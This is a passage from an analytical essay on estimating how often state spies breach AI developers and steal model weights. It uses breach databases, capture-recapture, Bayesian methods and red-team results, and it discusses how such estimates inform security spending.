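Reweighting corrects a dataset that has too many cases of one kind. Pollsters, for example, give more weight to young people's answers when their sample has too few young people. Verizon weights some of its non-breach data, such as phishing tests and scans for software flaws, so that each organisation counts equally, but its methodology describes no such weighting for breaches.

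Reweighting requires knowing each group's true share of all cases, and the recorded cases within a group must resemble the unrecorded ones. Verizon doesn't publish its cases by contributor, so outsiders can't correct for changes in who contributes. Even Verizon would struggle, because nobody knows what fraction of the world's breaches a forensic firm's clients or a counterintelligence agency's cases should represent. Reweighting by industry is more practical, but espionage cases differ from other cases within every industry because spies try not to be noticed.

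In an invented example, a dataset has 900 healthcare breaches, 1% of them espionage, and 100 software breaches, 16% of them espionage. The overall espionage share is 2.5%. If the two industries actually have equal numbers of breaches, reweighting raises the share to 8.5%.

If the dataset captures 6% of espionage breaches and 40% of the rest, as in the earlier illustration of the recording chain, the 16 software espionage cases represent about 267 real ones and the 84 others represent 210. The true share in software is then 56%. The same calculation for healthcare gives 6%, and the two average 31%. Reweighting moved the estimate in the right direction but left most of the error, because it could only change the weight of cases already in the dataset. The result is still a share of breaches, not a yearly rate.

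### Estimating missing cases from overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish are in a second catch. Breach researchers could do something similar with two lists. If one list has *n*₁ intrusions, the other has *n*₂ and they have *m* in common, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If one list has 40 intrusions, another has 30 and 12 are on both, the estimated total is 100. The two lists contain 58 different intrusions, so an estimated 42 are missing from both.

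Hajizada and Moore compared securities filings with news reports of attacks on listed companies. Their news list had 110 attacks, but it included only five of the 20 that they found separately in filings. If news reports cover 25% of all attacks on listed companies, there were about 440. The 95% interval for five out of 20 is 9% to 49%, so the total could be between about 220 and 1,270.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an intrusion more likely to be on the other. Journalists read securities filings, and companies find it hard to keep quiet about an attack that is already in the news. Such links increase the overlap and lower the estimate, so 440 is more likely to be too low than too high.

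The problem is worse for the DBIR and the VCDB, because Verizon adds VCDB records to its own data. If every VCDB case in a given year were also in the DBIR, the formula would give an estimate of zero cases missing from the DBIR. Outsiders couldn't count the overlap anyway, because contributors remove the victims' names before sending their cases.

The formula also assumes that every intrusion is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 intrusions, half of them noisy and half quiet, and two independent lists each catch 80% of the noisy ones and 5% of the quiet ones. Each list has about 42 cases, and about 32 are on both, so the formula gives 56 intrusions instead of 100, missing most of the quiet ones. Intrusions that nobody detects can't be on either list, so the overlap can't be used to estimate how many there are.

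Statisticians can relax some of these assumptions by using three or more lists. That helps with links between lists, but not with intrusions that by their nature appear on none of them. The method is therefore better suited to ransomware than to espionage.

### Combining thin data with expert judgement

AI developers have so little history of their own that one or two cases can multiply the estimate several times over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed thefts of model weights, but RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked. The models were Meta's and Mistral's. For a hypothetical 30 firm-years, a standard estimate would be 1.7% a year with no cases and 8.3% with two. Neither leak is known to have been the work of a state, so a developer would need to decide whether it is estimating espionage or any loss of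 control over weights.

Bayesian statistics lets an analyst add expert opinion to a small count by treating the opinion as imaginary observations. Suppose an expert thinks the rate is 10% a year, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of 50 firm-years of data, which adds five imaginary cases. If the real data has nine cases in 300 firm-years, the combined estimate is 14 cases in 350 firm-years, or 4% a year. If the analyst gives the opinion the weight of 500 firm-years instead, the estimate is 7.4%.

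The expert needs to know something that isn't in the data. If their opinion comes from the same nine news stories, the analyst would count those stories twice. The analyst also has to decide how much weight to give the opinion, which SaferAI's study suggests is difficult. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's should normally be less certain, but the correlation between distance from the group and uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts. One expert even gave an estimate for a factor with AI that was a third of the figure without it.

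The nine cases are intrusions that became public, whereas an expert who says 10% is probably thinking of all intrusions, so averaging the expert's figure with a rate based on the cases would mix two different quantities. It makes more sense to ask the expert what fraction of intrusions become public and use the answer to correct the count. Some of RAND's interviewees could probably estimate that fraction better than any public source can, but RAND published their views on feasibility, not a numerical estimate of the fraction.

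### Nine intrusions in 300 firm-years

Suppose an analyst follows 20 large technology companies from 2011 to 2025, or 300 firm-years, and knows of nine state intrusions. The count of nine comes from the audit, but the 20 companies are hypothetical.

A common way to estimate a rate from a small count is to use the Jeffreys prior, which assumes very little in advance and here adds half an intrusion to the count. The estimate is 9.5 / 300, or about 3.2% per firm-year. The posterior distribution of the intrusion rate is a gamma distribution with shape 9.5 and rate 300, and 90% of it lies between 1.7% and 5.0%.

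The rate of 1.7% to 5.0% covers only intrusions that became public. If 10% to 50% of all intrusions become public, the true rate is between 1.7% / 0.5, or about 3%, and 5.0% / 0.1, or 50%. These rates are average numbers of intrusions per company per year. Because a company can have more than one in a year, a rate of 50% means about a 39% chance of at least one.

More data would narrow the range only slightly:

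| Data | Recorded rate, 90% interval | Coverage | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 intrusions in 300 firm-years | 1.7% to 5.0% | 10% to 50% | 3% to 50% |
| 36 intrusions in 1,200 firm-years | 2.3% to 3.9% | 10% to 50% | 5% to 39% |
| 9 intrusions in 300 firm-years | 1.7% to 5.0% | Exactly 30% | 6% to 17% |

With four times as much data, the top of the range would still be nearly nine times the bottom. Knowing exactly what share of intrusions become public would reduce that ratio to three, even with nine cases. An analyst with a limited budget should therefore spend it on learning how many intrusions stay secret rather than on collecting more public cases.

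Dividing the lowest rate by the highest coverage, and the highest rate by the lowest coverage, combines two unlikely extremes each time. A simulation like SaferAI's would instead draw the rate and the coverage at random. If each doubling of coverage between 10% and 50% is equally likely, 90% of the results fall between about 5% and 34%, with a median of about 13%. If each percentage point is equally likely, the median is about 10%. The simulated range is narrower because the analyst chose a probability distribution for a guess, not because there is more evidence.

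The guess of 10% to 50% coverage could be wrong. If "vast majority" in RAND's interviews means 95%, coverage is 5%, and a recorded rate of 3.2% implies a true rate of 63%. But large technology companies probably disclose more than the average victim of a well-resourced state, so the range is not unreasonable for them.

The recorded rate also depends on which companies are in the class. Three of the nine intrusions were at Microsoft, and without it the estimate falls to 2.3%. If the analyst had followed 100 companies and found no more cases, the estimate would be 0.6%. Picking companies because they were victims makes the rate too high, so the analyst has to choose the companies before looking for intrusions.

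These numbers estimate the chance of an intrusion, not the chance of losing model weights. In five of the nine cases, intruders reached source code or secrets that the company's products depended on, but in others they seem to have reached only email or a staff directory. If a third of intrusions at an AI developer led to the theft of weights, the range of 3% to 50% would become 1% to 17%. That fraction is also a guess, but a developer can learn something about it by testing its own network.

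### How intruders get in

Breach data is much more reliable for estimating how spies get in once they have chosen a target. Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report found that 70% of espionage breaches began with an exploited software vulnerability. That figure can be roughly right even if the dataset contains only a few percent of all espionage, as long as it misses about the same share of each kind of intrusion.

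The dataset probably doesn't capture all intrusions equally well, since one software flaw can expose many victims at once and security firms look for such campaigns. But this error matters less for estimating the share of intrusions that use software flaws than for estimating the yearly rate. If intrusions through software flaws were twice as likely to reach the dataset as all others, a recorded share of 70% would mean a true share of 54%, and a developer would still make software flaws a priority. Similar uncertainty about coverage could double or halve the estimated yearly rate.

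A developer can use the percentage to compare defences without knowing how often states attack. If it could stop half of the intrusions that begin with a software flaw, and those are 70% of the total, it would prevent 35% of intrusions. That would lower a yearly rate of 5% to 3.3%, and a rate of 34% to 22%. This assumes that blocked spies give up. A determined state would try another way in, so the real benefit would be smaller.

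Verizon's 2026 report suggests that organisations could do better at fixing known flaws. They completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers have already exploited, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Faster fixes won't stop every attack, because attackers were using 29% of the listed flaws before they became public. An AI developer therefore also needs defences that work after an intruder is inside the network.

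Suppliers are another weak point. Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 edition, 60% more than the year before. Only 23% of third-party organisations had completely fixed missing or badly set up multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts. These figures cover breaches of all kinds, but they fit what has happened to AI developers. Cathedral, for example, got into Anthropic's systems through other companies' business software.

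Some ways of stealing secrets are nearly absent from the data because they leave little evidence. An employee can memorise a training method, for example, and a hidden microphone doesn't show up in network logs. RAND's list of 38 attack methods, which includes bribery, extortion and placing a spy as a job candidate, is a better checklist for these than any breach database.

### Adjusting the baseline with a company's own evidence

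Martin-Vegue's appendix to the 2026 DBIR advises companies to adjust the baseline for their industry, based partly on their own history. It also lists security test results, the ability to detect intruders and any security gaps that match those in other companies' breaches as strong evidence. It lists conversations with similar organisations and insurers' questionnaires as weaker evidence.

In the appendix's example, a hospital reads that stolen passwords are common in healthcare breaches. It has multifactor authentication on its email and patient records but not on remote access to its network. Attackers have successfully phished its staff twice in 18 months, and 28% of staff clicked on a simulated phishing message in its last test. The hospital concludes that it is more vulnerable than the baseline, extends multifactor authentication to remote access and starts monthly phishing tests. Six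 months later, the click rate has fallen to 8%.

A developer's history is much weaker evidence about espionage than the hospital's is about phishing, even if the developer's monitoring is good. If the true rate of intrusions is 13% a year, a developer that detects 80% of them has a 73% chance of finding none in three years, and one that detects 20% has a 92% chance. A developer that finds none therefore learns little about how well it detects intrusions or whether it is safe.

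Security tests are more useful because a developer can run them without waiting for a real attack. It can hire a "red team", specialists who try to break in as an attacker would, and record how often they reach the weights. This measures the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the result doesn't depend on whether anyone reports a breach. RAND recommends tests by outside teams that realistically simulate the relevant attackers. For its third security level, it recommends an elite team with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code.

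If a red team reached the weights in four of ten attempts, a developer could estimate an attacker's chance of success at roughly 40%. But it should treat that as a minimum for the most capable states, because no company can buy a test on their scale. Dean describes RAND's top category as operations with up to 1,000 people, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to succeed.

Martin-Vegue's appendix gives the direction of the adjustment but not its size. An analyst could estimate the size with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of an event by how much more likely the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. Suppose the baseline probability is 13%, and a red team is twice as likely to succeed at a company that spies will break into as at one they won't. If the red team succeeds, the odds rise from 0.15 to 0.30, and the probability from 13% to 23%. The factor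 of two is a judgement, but writing it down lets colleagues dispute it.

### Is such a wide range worth having?

Some critics think numbers like these make guesses look more reliable than they are. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one contributor supports asking experts to explain their predictions so that others can check the reasoning. But the contributor doubts that analysts learn much by multiplying a guessed chance of success by guessed numbers of attackers and attacks, and thinks modelling contributes much more in nuclear safety.

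The criticism is strong for estimates of frequency. Suppose an analyst guesses that between two and six states want a developer's weights, that each makes between 0.1 and one serious attempt a year, and that each attempt has a 10% to 60% chance of success. Multiplying these gives between 0.02 and 3.6 thefts a year. That 180-fold range is much wider than the 15-fold range from counting known intrusions. Splitting the question into parts helps only if the analyst knows more about the parts than about the whole.

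Murray and colleagues reply in their method paper that numerical predictions are easier to correct than verbal ones. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage stays the same, the modellers have a reason to review it, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is hard to refute. This argument is convincing for ransomware, which victims usually notice, but less so for the theft of model weights, because a year without a known theft would be consistent with almost any prediction.

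A better defence of the range is that many decisions don't depend on the exact number. A developer deciding how much to spend on protecting its weights needs the range for thefts, which is 1% to 17% a year if a third of intrusions lead to theft. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, and each of three security measures would cut the yearly chance of theft by a third. A measure pays for itself if the yearly chance of theft is above the measure's yearly cost divided by $333 million.

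| Yearly cost of the measure | Worth buying if the yearly rate of theft is above | Compared with a range of 1% to 17% |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.6% | Worth buying anywhere in the range |
| $20 million | 6% | Depends on the true rate |
| $200 million | 60% | Not worth buying anywhere in the range |

The range settles two of the three decisions. The third, whether to buy the $20 million measure, depends on the true rate, so a better estimate of coverage, or of how many intrusions lead to theft, would be worth paying for. The decisions also depend on the cost of a theft. If the harm to everyone, not just the developer, came to $10 billion, the $200 million measure would be worth buying at any rate above 6%. Because 6% is inside the range, that decision would depend on the true rate too.

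Reducing the range to its middle value can still mislead. For intrusions that value is 13%, which becomes about 4% for thefts. A board that hears "4% a year" may reject the $20 million measure because 4% is below 6%, although the true rate could easily be twice as high. The developer would do better to give the board the whole range, the coverage it assumed and the rate at which each decision would change.
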